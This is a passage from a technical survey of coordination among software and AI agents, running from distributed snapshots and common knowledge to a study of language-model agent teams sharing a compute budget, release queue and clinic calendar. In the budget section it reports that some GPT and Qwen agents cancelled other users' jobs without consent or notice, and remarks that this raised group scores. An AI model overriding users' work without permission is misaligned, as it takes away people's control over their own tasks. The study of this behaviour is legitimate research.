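Checks between pairs of agents miss this conflict when the agents compare which shifts are possible. If each agent commits to a definite shift, at least one pair will notice a mismatch. Heng warns that agents usually exchange possibilities, such as constraints and draft plans.

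Pairwise checks are enough when the overlaps between agents form a tree, as in a chain of handovers or a team whose members each deal only with one hub. This is an older result from database theory. When the overlaps form a loop, pairwise checks can miss a conflict, and so can checks of larger groups. For example, a hundred agents in a ring might each have to work the same shift as the next, except for one neighbouring pair that must work different shifts. Any 99 of these requirements can be met at once, but not all hundred.

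In this example, a contradiction is easy to find by assigning one agent a shift and following the requirements around the ring. Repairing contradictions can be much harder in a large network of such "same" and "different" requirements, because finding the fewest requirements to change is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. Most computer scientists expect that none exists.

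Heng looked for such loops in public results from programs that match terms across seven vocabularies about academic conferences. The programs work on two vocabularies at a time and link terms that seem to mean the same thing. A chain of these links can lead through other vocabularies and back to a different term in the first one. One such chain made "author" equivalent to "author of paper". Of 45 complete networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained at least one conflict that no pairwise check could find. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for this share is 37% to 65%.

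Some conflicts of this kind may not be mistakes. In the 2025 data, 42% of the links on conflicting chains were missing from an expert-made reference list, compared with 27% of other links. But the list is incomplete, so a missing link may still be correct. The data also come from matching programs, so they do not measure how often planning agents make inconsistent agreements.

In a further experiment, gpt-6-sol did 40 matching tasks, all chosen because they contained a hidden conflict. When one agent saw all the proposed links, no conflicts remained. When a separate agent handled each pair of vocabularies, conflicts remained in nine tasks, and a pairwise check found none of them. A check of the whole network found all nine. But every agent on a faulty chain then dropped its own link, so the team removed 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

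### Recording a state that makes sense

Checking the whole system requires information about all of it, but readings taken at different times may be inconsistent. Suppose the yard has a single crane permit, which agents pass to one another by message. Agent A has the permit at 9:00:00 and sends it to agent B at 9:00:01, and the message is still in transit at 9:00:02. A monitor can read both agents and the messages in transit, but not all at the same time.

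| Item read | One order of reading | Another order of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9:00:00, has the permit | 9:00:02, no permit |
| Messages in transit | 9:00:02, one permit | 9:00:00, none |
| Agent B | 9:00:02, no permit | 9:00:02, no permit |
| Permits found | 2 | 0 |

Each reading is accurate, but together they can show two permits or none, even though the yard always had exactly one. A monitor that found none might issue a replacement, and two agents could then use the crane at once.

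Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), solved this problem without stopping the system or giving the agents a common clock. Their method assumes that no messages get lost and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. It uses a special message called a marker:

1. Any agent can start by recording its own state. It then sends a marker to every agent it can message, before sending anything else.
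2. An agent that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so at once, and sends out its own markers. It records the channel that delivered the marker as empty.
3. An agent that has already recorded its state lists the messages that have arrived on that channel since then and before the marker. Those messages were in transit.

In the yard, A records that it has the permit, sends a marker to B and then sends the permit. The marker arrives first, so B records that it has no permit and that nothing is in transit from A. The snapshot shows one permit, held by A. If A instead records its state after sending the permit, and B records its state while the permit is on its way, the permit reaches B before A's marker. B then records the permit as in transit, and the snapshot again shows one permit.

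The snapshot may still show a combination of states that never existed at any instant. Suppose A records its state, then sends B a message, and a second later B sends A a message. If A's marker is slow, B records its state only after sending its own message. The snapshot then shows B's message as sent and A's as unsent, although A sent first. This does no harm, because neither message affected the other, and sending them in the opposite order would have led to the same result. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could always have passed through the recorded state between the state it was in when the recording began and the state it was in when the recording ended.

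A snapshot is therefore reliable evidence about *stable properties*, which stay true once they become true. Deadlock is stable unless somebody intervenes. If a snapshot shows a deadlock, the agents are still deadlocked when the recording ends. If it shows none, they were not deadlocked when the recording began, but they may be by the end. A snapshot gives no such assurance about conditions that come and go, such as a long queue at the crane.

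### Knowing what the others know

Some joint actions require each agent to know what the others know. Suppose two cranes must lift a long beam at exactly the same time, because the beam will fall if only one lifts. Their agents communicate by radio, which sometimes loses messages, and neither will lift unless some message gets through. This is a version of the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together.

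Agent A proposes noon. It cannot lift safely until it knows that B received the proposal, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then cannot lift safely until it knows that A received the acknowledgement, and so on. No number of messages is enough. Suppose a procedure worked after some number of deliveries. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so the sender must lift either way. The receiver must then also lift either way, so the last message was unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message and leaves the agents lifting without communication, which contradicts the starting assumption. Any procedure that never lets one crane lift alone therefore prevents both from lifting at all.

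The agents lack *common knowledge* of the plan, which would require that everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that when message delivery is not guaranteed, communication cannot create common knowledge that would not have existed without it.

Some tasks need fewer levels, but it can still matter whether an announcement is public. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows, since her own forehead might be clean. Their father announces to both that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Each then realises that the other would have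 said yes on seeing a clean forehead, so both say yes the second time. Telling each child privately would not have worked, because Alice still wouldn't have known that Bob knew somebody was muddy.

The impossibility result matters less in practice than it may seem. If the radio loses one message in a hundred, independently, the chance of losing ten copies in a row is one in 10²⁰. Agents with a common clock can also follow a rule installed in advance, such as "lift at noon". Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that are enough when agents need to act only within a fixed time of one another, or eventually. According to *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023), this work began a line of research on forms of common knowledge suited to coordinating actions. If everything the agents know came from a memory they all share, there would be no gap between the levels.

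### Planning without a common view

When agents cannot exchange messages often enough while they work, somebody must decide in advance what each agent should do after every sequence of readings it might receive. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) measured how hard this is.

In this model, the system's state changes partly by chance and partly because of what the agents do. All the agents share one goal, so their incentives don't conflict. The planner has the full model and must determine whether any set of rules, one for each agent, can reach a target score within a fixed number of steps.

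| Who sees what | Difficulty of planning |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One agent with a partial view | PSPACE-complete: probably not solvable in polynomial time |
| Two or more agents with separate partial views | NEXP-complete: certainly not solvable in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the last row, any method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, which is impractical for all but very small problems. With three or more agents, the problem stays this hard even if their combined views always reveal the full state.

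The proof uses a puzzle in which two agents each see one randomly chosen square on a grid and must place a tile on it without seeing the other's square. If the squares are next to each other, the tiles must match, and if they are the same square, the tiles must be identical. The agents can be sure of success only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire grid, and the grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle.

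A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as a set of probabilities for the current state, and plan from those. Agents with separate views have no such common summary, because one agent's best action depends on what another will do, and that depends on readings the first has not seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies this as the reason planning is harder for these agents, and notes that making every reading public turns the problem back into centralised planning.

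Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not reduce the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. This is probably because a team that cannot share everything freely must also plan which messages are worth sending. They also found that when agents work towards particular goals, a planner can solve some useful cases in polynomial time. Worst-case results therefore do not rule out good plans for a particular system, especially if its agents rarely affect one another.

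### What the agents must share

Sharing every reading is often too slow or costly, or breaches privacy, so designers need to know what they can leave out. A fact matters if it changes which actions are valid. For example, an agent that loads containers needs to know each container's destination, but not its colour unless a loading rule depends on it.

A runtime that checks other agents' proposals needs more information than an agent choosing its own action. The agent needs only one action that is valid in every situation it cannot rule out, but a checker that must judge every proposal correctly has to tell two situations apart whenever an action is valid in only one of them. For example, a record that the crane has "some hours left" could mean one hour or ten. A checker with that record could safely approve a one-hour job, but it would need the number of hours to judge a request for five.

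Heng proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-hard. Each fact the yard could record, such as a destination or a customs stamp, distinguishes some pairs of situations. The designer must choose facts that together distinguish every pair with different valid actions, and choosing the fewest is equivalent to set cover, a well-known hard problem.

Finding a set of facts sufficient to identify valid actions is easier than finding the smallest such set. A program can look for two situations that look the same under the chosen facts but have different valid actions, add a fact that separates them, and repeat until no such pair remains. It can then remove any unnecessary facts. In 200 simulated purchasing projects whose rules changed along the way, this method made no errors and used 28% of the resources needed to share every field, compared with 25.5% for the smallest sufficient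 sets. But the projects were small enough for the program to list every possible situation. A real yard may depend on a fact that nobody listed, which the program could not find by searching the listed facts.

Sharing the right facts does not ensure that agents act on them. In another of Heng's studies, teams that could see a running count of their shared budget still overspent it in four of five runs.

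The facts that determine which actions are valid now may not be enough to determine which will be valid next. Suppose that agents can book the crane for only one hour at a time. A record that shows only whether any hours are left is enough to judge the next booking, but not the one after it, because the next booking might use the last hour. A runtime that keeps its own record up to date must therefore store the number of hours left, even though the present decision does not require it.

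Even an accurate record of the calendar and the network shows only what agents will be allowed to do, not what they will choose. Just after 8:41 on the morning of the double booking, agents A and B had both read the calendar and neither had written to it. The record would have shown a free slot at nine o'clock and no messages in transit. To predict the clash, somebody would also have needed to know that both agents intended to book that slot.

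## Simulations of factories, fleets and teams of planning agents

Agents A and B could have avoided their clash over the crane if each had told the other what it intended to book. Since the 1980s, researchers have used simulations to test how much agents benefit from exchanging plans and how much they need to tell each other.

### Partial global planning

Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser developed *partial global planning* and tested it on a simulated network of sensor stations that track vehicles. Suppose a lorry drives from station A's area into station B's, through a strip of road that both stations cover. Left to themselves, both stations may spend time analysing the strip. With partial global planning, they work as follows:

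1. Each station plans its own work and sends the other a summary, such as "the strip first, then the western road".
2. A station that receives a summary looks for overlaps with its own plan. Here, both plans concern the same lorry and both include the strip.
3. The station merges the overlapping plans into a *partial global plan* and changes its own schedule to fit. A might analyse the strip and promise B the result, while B starts on the eastern road.
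4. When a station's own plan changes, it decides whether revising the joint plan is worth the time and effort.

No station needs a complete view. In *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers*, Durfee and Lesser accepted that the stations' copies of the joint plan might be incomplete, out of date and inconsistent with one another. They aimed for satisfactory cooperation in conditions that changed too fast for complete agreement.

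The last step involves a trade-off that Durfee and Lesser studied in a simulated network in *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*. If A is running two minutes late, B can rearrange its work or carry on with a slightly outdated plan. *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations* (Lesser and Corkill, 2014) reports that carrying on was sometimes better. In one case it was better even ignoring the overhead of messages and replanning, because agents that responded to every deviation changed their joint plan on every cycle and kept having to backtrack.

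Decker (1995), in *Environment Centered Analysis and Design of Coordination Mechanisms*, turned the method into a set of five separate mechanisms, called generalised partial global planning. They work alongside each agent's own scheduler, and a designer can use any of them without the rest. In the freight yard, they would work roughly like this:

- Agents tell each other about the parts of their work that affect one another.
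- They pass on results that others need.
- If two agents plan the same job, such as inspecting a wagon, one does it and shares the result.
- If a lorry cannot leave until the crane has loaded it, the crane's agent commits to a finishing time.
- If sorting the pallets first would merely speed up the loading, the sorting agent tries to finish early enough to help.

Decker argued that no single way of coordinating agents is best in every situation. For example, agents gain more from adapting to each new problem when tasks are uncertain and vary widely. Decker's experiments used randomly generated, abstract tasks, so the results can be used to compare mechanisms but not to measure how often real work contains each kind of dependency.

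Agents that exchange information selectively must also know what to ask for. Toshiharu Sugawara and Lesser studied this in 1998 using agents that diagnosed faults in computer networks. They compared an agent's local view of an episode with a more global view to find which missing fact had caused coordination to fail. According to Decker, the things to learn in Sugawara's diagnosis problem are which situation is occurring and which scheduling strategy is right for it. This puts the idea behind Heng's observation-aliasing theorem to practical use, because an agent that cannot tell two situations apart needs a fact that distinguishes them. However, somebody has to assemble the more global view first, and this usually happens after the harm has occurred.

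### Helicopter teams that waited for ever

In the mid-1990s, Milind Tambe's group built programs that flew simulated attack helicopters in military training exercises. A company of up to eight helicopters flew to a holding point, where most waited while one or two scouts went ahead. When the scouts reported back, the others moved forward, attacked and returned to base.

At first, the programmers wrote a separate coordination rule for each occasion, such as "after scouting, tell the helicopters that are waiting". This worked with two or three pilots. As the exercises of 1995 and 1996 brought in more helicopters and more complex missions, the teams began to fail in ways nobody had foreseen. The programmers could add a rule for each failure only after seeing it, and new failures kept appearing.

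Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, lists nine of these failures and explains how a later version of the software deals with each.

| What happened | What the later version does |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off an attack and flew home alone | The commander makes sure the team knows the attack is over |
| A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the team planned a needless detour | The pilot tells the team that it no longer needs a detour |
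| A pilot processed its orders early and left without the others | Pilots wait until the whole team has committed itself |
| Busy pilots missed the commander's instructions | Pilots wait until the whole team has committed itself |
| The only scout crashed, and the others waited indefinitely for its report | The team recognises that it has failed and goes home |
| Only a scout survived, and it waited indefinitely for the rest | The scout recognises that the mission has failed and goes home |
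| The orders named no scout, so everyone waited | Another part of the team takes over the scouting |
| Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the team did not conclude that its mission was over | Pilots report their state, and the team concludes that it cannot continue |
| Interference on a shared radio channel blocked a commander's first message, and the company waited indefinitely | The commander repeats the message if nobody answers |

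All these pilots wanted the same mission to succeed, so conflicting incentives played no part. Some pilots did not know something a teammate knew, such as that the enemy vehicle had been destroyed. One pilot left too early, and when no scout was named, nobody was responsible for scouting.

The later version, called STEAM, replaced the pilots' separate rules with a general model of teamwork based on *joint commitment*. The members of a team are jointly committed to a task if they all know that it is unfinished, they all want it done, and each accepts a duty to make sure the whole team knows if it privately discovers that the task is finished, impossible or no longer relevant. One agent requests the commitment, which takes effect only if all the others confirm.

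This is why the commander can no longer fly home alone. The commander may be right to end the attack, but still has a duty to tell the others. The same rule applies to every joint task, so the programmers don't need to predict each way a task might end.

STEAM also records how a joint task depends on its members. Scouting the battle position requires both a scout and a group that waits, so losing either makes the task impossible. The attack can continue as long as at least one helicopter can fight. Each pilot can use these conditions to work out when to give up or reassign a role, provided it knows what has happened to its teammates.

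Tambe reports that STEAM avoided almost all the earlier failures in test runs, including the nine in the table. In two of the nine, however, the mission was still lost, and the only improvement was that the helicopters stopped waiting. The radio remedy is also incomplete because repeated messages cannot guarantee common knowledge over an unreliable channel, as in the example of the two cranes and the beam. Tambe cites Halpern and Moses on this point and leaves the problem to future work.

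The general model's 283 teamwork rules worked without any additions in a second simulation, in which escort helicopters protected troop transports. In simulated football, the programmers could reuse only 38% of the rules, partly because the players often failed to notice a teammate's mistake, such as a failed pass, and so could not tell when their duties to the team applied.

### Noticing that a team has come apart

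The pilots in these exercises often did not notice when they had failed to coordinate. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, describe three helicopters that were supposed to fly to an agreed point, where two would land while the third scouted ahead. Because of a faulty sensor, one of the two missed the point and flew on with the scout. Each agent assumed that the others were acting as agreed because it had received no message to the contrary.

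Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of failure reports from the helicopter and football simulations. The agents involved did not detect the error in any of them. Human observers usually spotted it quickly, even without knowing the cause, because they could see, for example, one attacker land while the other flew on. In a preliminary count, more than 30% of the reported failures involved a breakdown in the relationship between agents, such as a disagreement about which plan they were following.

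The remedy was for agents to infer their teammates' plans from what they could see and compare those plans with their own. An attacker that saw its partner land could suspect a disagreement even if the radio had failed. This check requires a record of how the agents' plans should relate, such as "both attackers land at the same point". A log of only one agent's progress would show a normal flight.

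A team is harder to monitor from one central place than from within. Kaminka and Tambe proved that a central monitor that is uncertain about the agents' plans can guarantee no false alarms or no missed failures, but not both, and it has to watch every agent. Team members have the advantage of knowing their own plans, and when they did the monitoring, a simpler method could guarantee both while watching only certain key members. These guarantees cover only disagreements between teammates, so the monitoring could still miss a failure when the whole team agrees on a plan that does not work.

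### How much agents should tell each other

Tambe's agents decided whether a message was worth sending. Let τ be the probability that teammates do not already know a fact, C the cost of the confusion if they remain unaware of it, and c the cost of sending the message. The agent sends it only if

τ × C > c.

If the risk of sending a radio message is 2 points and the harm from confusion would be 50, the agent should send the message whenever the chance that its teammates lack the information exceeds 4%. In practice, STEAM used only the values low, medium and high, and programmers had to supply the ratings for risk and harm.

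To test the rule, Tambe compared three teams of four helicopters in six conditions, including poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages. The "balanced" team used the rule and completed its mission in every condition. The "cautious" team always communicated and also completed every mission, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages and did not send fewer when the penalty rose. The "reckless" team sent only the most critical messages and got stuck on the way to the battle position even in normal conditions.

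A team that communicates too little can still pass a test. In the transport simulation, a reckless team completed one mission with only one or two messages. When Tambe made the transports reach the meeting point late, the reckless team performed badly, while the balanced team coped. Most of the balanced team's messages would have looked unnecessary if he had tested only the first scenario.

Sending all information to every agent can overload a system. In *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dutta, Jennings and Moreau (2005) simulated a wireless telephone network in which agents allocated bandwidth to calls. When every agent broadcast every change in its state, the program ran out of memory even on the smallest network with the lightest traffic. The simulation ran on one computer with two gigabytes of memory, so a real network might have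 handled the broadcasts better.

Dutta and colleagues instead had agents share their state only after finishing a task, and only with the agents that had worked on it with them. This connected up to 60% more calls than an established method and, in some settings, needed only a quarter as many messages. For calls to distant destinations under heavy traffic, the improvement exceeded 1,000%, which makes sense because agents that learn only from their neighbours know little about distant parts of the network.

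Agents can also respond to information too quickly. Lesser and Corkill recall an early study of traffic lights, each controlled by an agent that repeatedly adjusted its timings to suit its neighbours. When neighbouring agents changed their timings together, each was responding to a pattern that no longer existed. Herding in Mitzenmacher's queues had a similar cause. The traffic lights worked better when the agents made smaller changes or updated less often. In another study, agents solved a shared problem faster and more reliably when they deliberately delayed some messages.

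Lesser and Corkill warn that no formal theory yet explains when such delays help. They also observe that agents usually affect each other less than one would expect from a list of their connections, and that most wrong coordination decisions do little harm. Simple coordination methods work well when there is very little work or far too much. More elaborate coordination is useful mainly at workloads between these extremes, and only if the agents are predictable enough to plan around.

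Agents also need some freedom to change what they have promised each other. In *Embracing Conflicts*, Gallagher (2009) simulated teams whose schedules contradicted each other because messages arrived late or jobs took longer than planned. Teams that repaired these contradictions as they arose did significantly better than a team that scheduled cautiously to prevent them. Agents that could renegotiate promised times also did better than agents that always kept to them.

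Gallagher compared two ways to renegotiate a chain of dependent jobs. In one, an agent could see the whole chain. In the other, it saw only the jobs immediately before and after its own, and requests passed from agent to agent. The schedules were equally good, but the more limited view required far less communication.

In another method, shortly before a job began, its agent tested whether the schedule would break if the job took unusually long. If so, the agents arranged a backup job. This worked better than repairing the schedule after a failure, but it required an estimate of how much each job's duration might vary.

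### Changing the rules instead of sharing more

Altmann and colleagues define emergence by comparing a global specification with local ones, and they tested this definition in two small grid worlds. Some agents planned routes with a fixed algorithm, while others had learned by trial and error. Each agent chose its behaviour without considering the other, much like robots from different suppliers.

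In the first world, two agents had to collect all the coins in as few steps as possible. Both sometimes headed for the same coin, and the one that started closer got there first. The loser then went for the next coin, arrived late again, and could follow the winner to the end without collecting anything. In one layout with five coins, this took 20 steps. The agents collected every coin, so a test that checked only the final result would have missed the wasted effort.

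In the second world, each agent had to pass through the same doorway to reach a target in the other's room. Either agent alone would have walked straight through, but they started at equal distances from the door, met there and blocked each other until the run ended after 30 steps.

For the agents with fixed algorithms, the researchers changed the cost of steps in different parts of the grid. In the coin world, this sent one agent up instead of right, and the two divided the coins between them. In the doorway world, it made one route longer, so the agents no longer arrived together. For the learning agents in the coin world, the researchers instead changed the rule that picked each agent's next coin, so that a coin counted as further away if the other agent was on the path to it. In the doorway world, one learning agent took a short detour first.

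Both kinds of agent showed the chasing behaviour in 15 of 20 random coin layouts. The changes saved at least four steps on average over the 20 layouts. In the doorway world, both agents reached their targets in 13 steps with the detour and in an average of 16.8 steps with the altered costs.

The altered costs worked even though neither agent learned anything about the other. A one-way aisle in a warehouse prevents head-on meetings in a similar way. But the researchers designed each remedy after seeing the failure, and the costs suited that grid. In the coin world, an agent might not discover that its path crossed the other's until just before it reached the coin, too late to avoid the wasted trip. In the doorway world, training succeeded in only six of ten attempts.

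### Myopia in factories and a hybrid planner

Specialists in manufacturing control use the word *myopia* for the loss caused by machines or orders making purely local decisions. Suppose a drilling job arrives at 9:00. It would take 20 minutes on machine 1 or 30 on machine 2, so its agent chooses machine 1. At 9:05 a one-hour milling job arrives, which only machine 1 can do. It has to wait until 9:20 and ends at 10:20. If the drilling job had gone to machine 2, it would have ended at 9:30, ten minutes later, but the milling job would have ended at 10:05, fifteen minutes earlier. To see that machine 2 was the better choice, the drilling job's agent would have needed to know that the milling job was coming.

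A central scheduler with the full order book could reserve machine 1, but it might take too long to replan whenever something changed. Some designs therefore combine local and global decisions, as Zambrano Rey and colleagues did in 2014 for a factory scheduler.

Frasheri, Miloradović and colleagues, in *GLocal*, tested such a combination with ten simulated robots. The robots shared 50, 100 or 150 tasks spread over a square with sides of 200 metres, and each task needed a particular type of equipment. A central planner gave every robot its first list of tasks. The researchers then made up to seven robots break down during the work, and compared three ways to reassign the unfinished tasks:

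- *Central planner only.* A robot that discovered a breakdown asked for a completely new plan, and all the robots waited for it.
- *Agents only.* The robot that discovered the breakdown offered each task to the robots within 100 metres and gave it to the most suitable one.
- *Hybrid.* The robots first tried to divide the tasks among themselves, and called the central planner only if at least one task found no taker.

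Frasheri and colleagues ran every combination 30 times, with the same robots failing under all three methods. With no breakdowns, the methods gave identical results. With one or two, the central planner finished the work soonest, because its better plans saved more time than they took to make. As breakdowns increased, the hybrid became the fastest. With seven breakdowns and at least 100 tasks, the central planner was the slowest.

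The hybrid called the central planner between 1 and 3.5 times per run on average, so the robots spent less time waiting. They sent more messages than with the central planner alone, but generally fewer than with agents only. The number of breakdowns at which the hybrid became the best choice also depended on the central planner's speed. A faster planner would probably have remained the best choice through more breakdowns.

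None of the three methods gave the robots accurate information about the global state. At each step, a robot exchanged information with one randomly chosen robot nearby, so reports of finished tasks spread slowly. If a robot broke down before it could report a finished task, the others might assign that task again. The central planner could make the same mistake, because it relied on information from the robot that called it. A shared record of completed tasks could have prevented these repeat assignments, but a better planner would not have.

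The experiment also simplified the work and the breakdowns. Each task took a single time step once a robot arrived, and no task had to wait for another, whereas real orders can take different lengths of time and depend on one another. The robots either worked perfectly or stopped completely, but a real robot with a loose gripper might keep moving and report deliveries that it had dropped on the way. The simulated robots reassigned a task if they found that its robot had broken down, or if they still did not know the task's status when a timer ran out, but they had no procedure for catching a task wrongly reported as finished.

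Simulations can still surprise the people who build them, as the helicopter exercises did. The scout's fatal crash revealed a flaw in the team's plan, but it could happen only because the simulated world contained hills. A simulation cannot show the risk from a hazard it leaves out, or how often the hazards it includes would occur in a working yard.

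## Experiments in which AI agents share a budget, a calendar or a release queue

The agents in those simulations followed rules that researchers had written or trained for one kind of task. A language-model agent can take a request in ordinary English, read a shared policy and message other agents, even if nobody has programmed it to coordinate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well such agents coordinate their plans when each works for a different person.

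They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a release queue, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups shared a food order or a booking. Current models could easily handle each request alone, but the group could not have everything it wanted. The main comparison was between three arrangements:

- *Coordinator.* One agent receives every user's request and acts for all of them.
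- *Talking team.* Each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other.
- *Silent team.* Each user has a separate agent, and the agents cannot message each other.

| Setting | Score | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: talking team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: talking team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
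| Release queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group order or booking | Runs that honoured one user's special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The table covers two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Their coordinators did better in all four settings, but the teams failed for different reasons. Paliskara and colleagues also tested remedies in each setting, which helps show which single change would have prevented the failure.

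### A budget that nobody divided

In the computing setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs to run overnight. All the jobs drew on one budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. One of the researchers, Nadia, had 40 jobs that would provide evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Another, Rosa, had two jobs that could wait until Friday.

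Every job started automatically, so an agent that did nothing still spent the budget. Without intervention, the jobs would together use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Each researcher's work needed 15 hours, so nearly all the jobs would stop about a third of the way through. Running only Nadia's jobs and half of another researcher's ten experiments would take 99 million tokens, and all of them would finish by morning, but a plan like this required the agents to stop jobs that somebody wanted.

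Teams whose agents did not communicate reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, even though a dashboard showed every agent all the jobs and their spending, and any agent could cancel any job. The main cause was that no agent was responsible for the shared limit. The dashboard also did not show how much each job mattered to its owner.

The researchers then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead raised the score, by 13 to 57 percentage points, whether it controlled the jobs or only gave advice. With four or eight users, a lead told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator. However, the researchers asked the lead to get as much value as possible from each token, but asked the coordinator only to serve all the users as well as it could, so the coordinator might have done as well with the lead's instructions.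 Because of technical errors, the researchers also discarded many of Sonnet 5's runs, including 121 of 200 in one four-user test of the lead.

A smaller share of agents ever acted in larger teams. For Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol it fell from 82% to 25%. Part of this fall may come from the simulation. The agents took turns on a single clock, and when one agent chose to wait, up to an hour passed for all of them. An agent late in the order could therefore get its first turn after much of the budget had gone. The larger teams also worked on different scenarios, so the figures do not isolate the effect of team size.

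The GPT and Qwen models stopped other users' jobs without consent or notice between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This makes sense when the budget is too small, because stopping the less valuable jobs benefits the group even if their owners never agreed. Sonnet 5 itself judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

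### A queue in the wrong order

In the release setting, four programmers each wanted a faulty change to shared software fixed and merged before a deadline. Every change had to pass tests on one or two shared machines. In the hardest scenario, testing all four changes took 130 minutes on a single machine, but only 105 remained. The best plan was to merge three, including a security fix, and drop the fourth, which added a text-formatting option.

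The agents knew that not every change would fit, and they had instructions to merge the most valuable set. But the queue was first come, first served. In pairs of changes that a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19–49% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random order. The coordinators put the more valuable change first 97–100% of the time.

The researchers tried several remedies, with these results in the hardest scenario:

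| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Talking team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead that has no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the release manager's priority order | 97% | 67% |
| Same, and the owner of the last change must stand down | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead that both know the order | 45% | 67% |
| Same, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |

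Appointing a lead alone made the result worse. The teams did best when they had a priority order and, in most cases, a clear rule about who had to give way. Each of the last four rows is based on only four or five runs per model, so small differences between them mean little. The coordinator never received the priority order and might also have improved with it.

The arrangement in the last row averaged 97% across all three release scenarios for both models. So an owner who can say in advance what matters most may not need to put one agent in charge of everything.

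### Facts scattered over several calls

The clinic's calendar was already full. To book an urgent patient for the same day, an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment and then find that person another one. Each caller had a separate agent, so a team had between 17 and 52 agents.

In half the scenarios, patients gave all the important facts in one call, and in the rest the facts were scattered over two to five calls. For example, Dennis Ashfold takes warfarin, which thins the blood, and rings at 8:00 to move next week's routine blood test. At 9:16 his daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that her father has just started an antibiotic. According to his medical record, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any drug that interacts with warfarin, as this antibiotic does. Neither call seems urgent alone, but together they mean he needs an appointment today.

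| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: talking team | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: talking team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

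GPT-5.6-sol gives the clearest evidence that information got lost between agents. When the facts were scattered, its team's success rate fell from 93% to 57%, though its coordinator did almost as well as when they were not. Scattering the facts lowered the success rate of Sonnet 5's team by 40 percentage points and that of its coordinator by 29, so much of the difficulty must lie in connecting the facts, even when one agent has received them all. Scattering made almost no difference to Opus 5, whose team did much worse than its coordinator either way.

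Opus 5's agents often had the information but did not act on it. In the scattered scenarios, at least one agent held every important fact by the end of the run for 80% of the patients they missed. For 57%, the agent that last acted for the patient held all the facts when it acted. These agents usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Missing information mattered more for Sonnet 5, because a single agent held all the facts for only 47% of the patients its teams missed. Its agents tended to offer something else, such as a place on the waiting list or self-care advice.

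Better communication cannot help an agent that has the facts and makes the wrong choice. In Altmann and colleagues' terms, such an agent fails its own local specification, so this kind of failure is not emergent. Paliskara and colleagues corrected much of it with three written rules. Under these rules, agents could offer an urgent patient only a same-day visit, had to act on information from any caller, and had to book the patient before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5's teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5's.

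Both results are higher than the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%, but the coordinators did not have the rules. The first rule also comes close to telling the agents how the researchers would score them. The choice of scenarios, however, favours the coordinators, because the researchers had screened for ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well.

Silent teams matched or beat talking teams in the clinic for four of the five models. With Opus 5, silent teams scored 81.0% and talking teams 69.5%. Silent agents could still read the shared calendar and the notes that other agents had left on patients' records, so they could pass on facts without sending messages. Sending a message also ended the sender's turn, so other agents could act before the sender had booked its patient. Silent teams did very badly in the computing setting, which had no shared notes.

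### Messages that arrived too late

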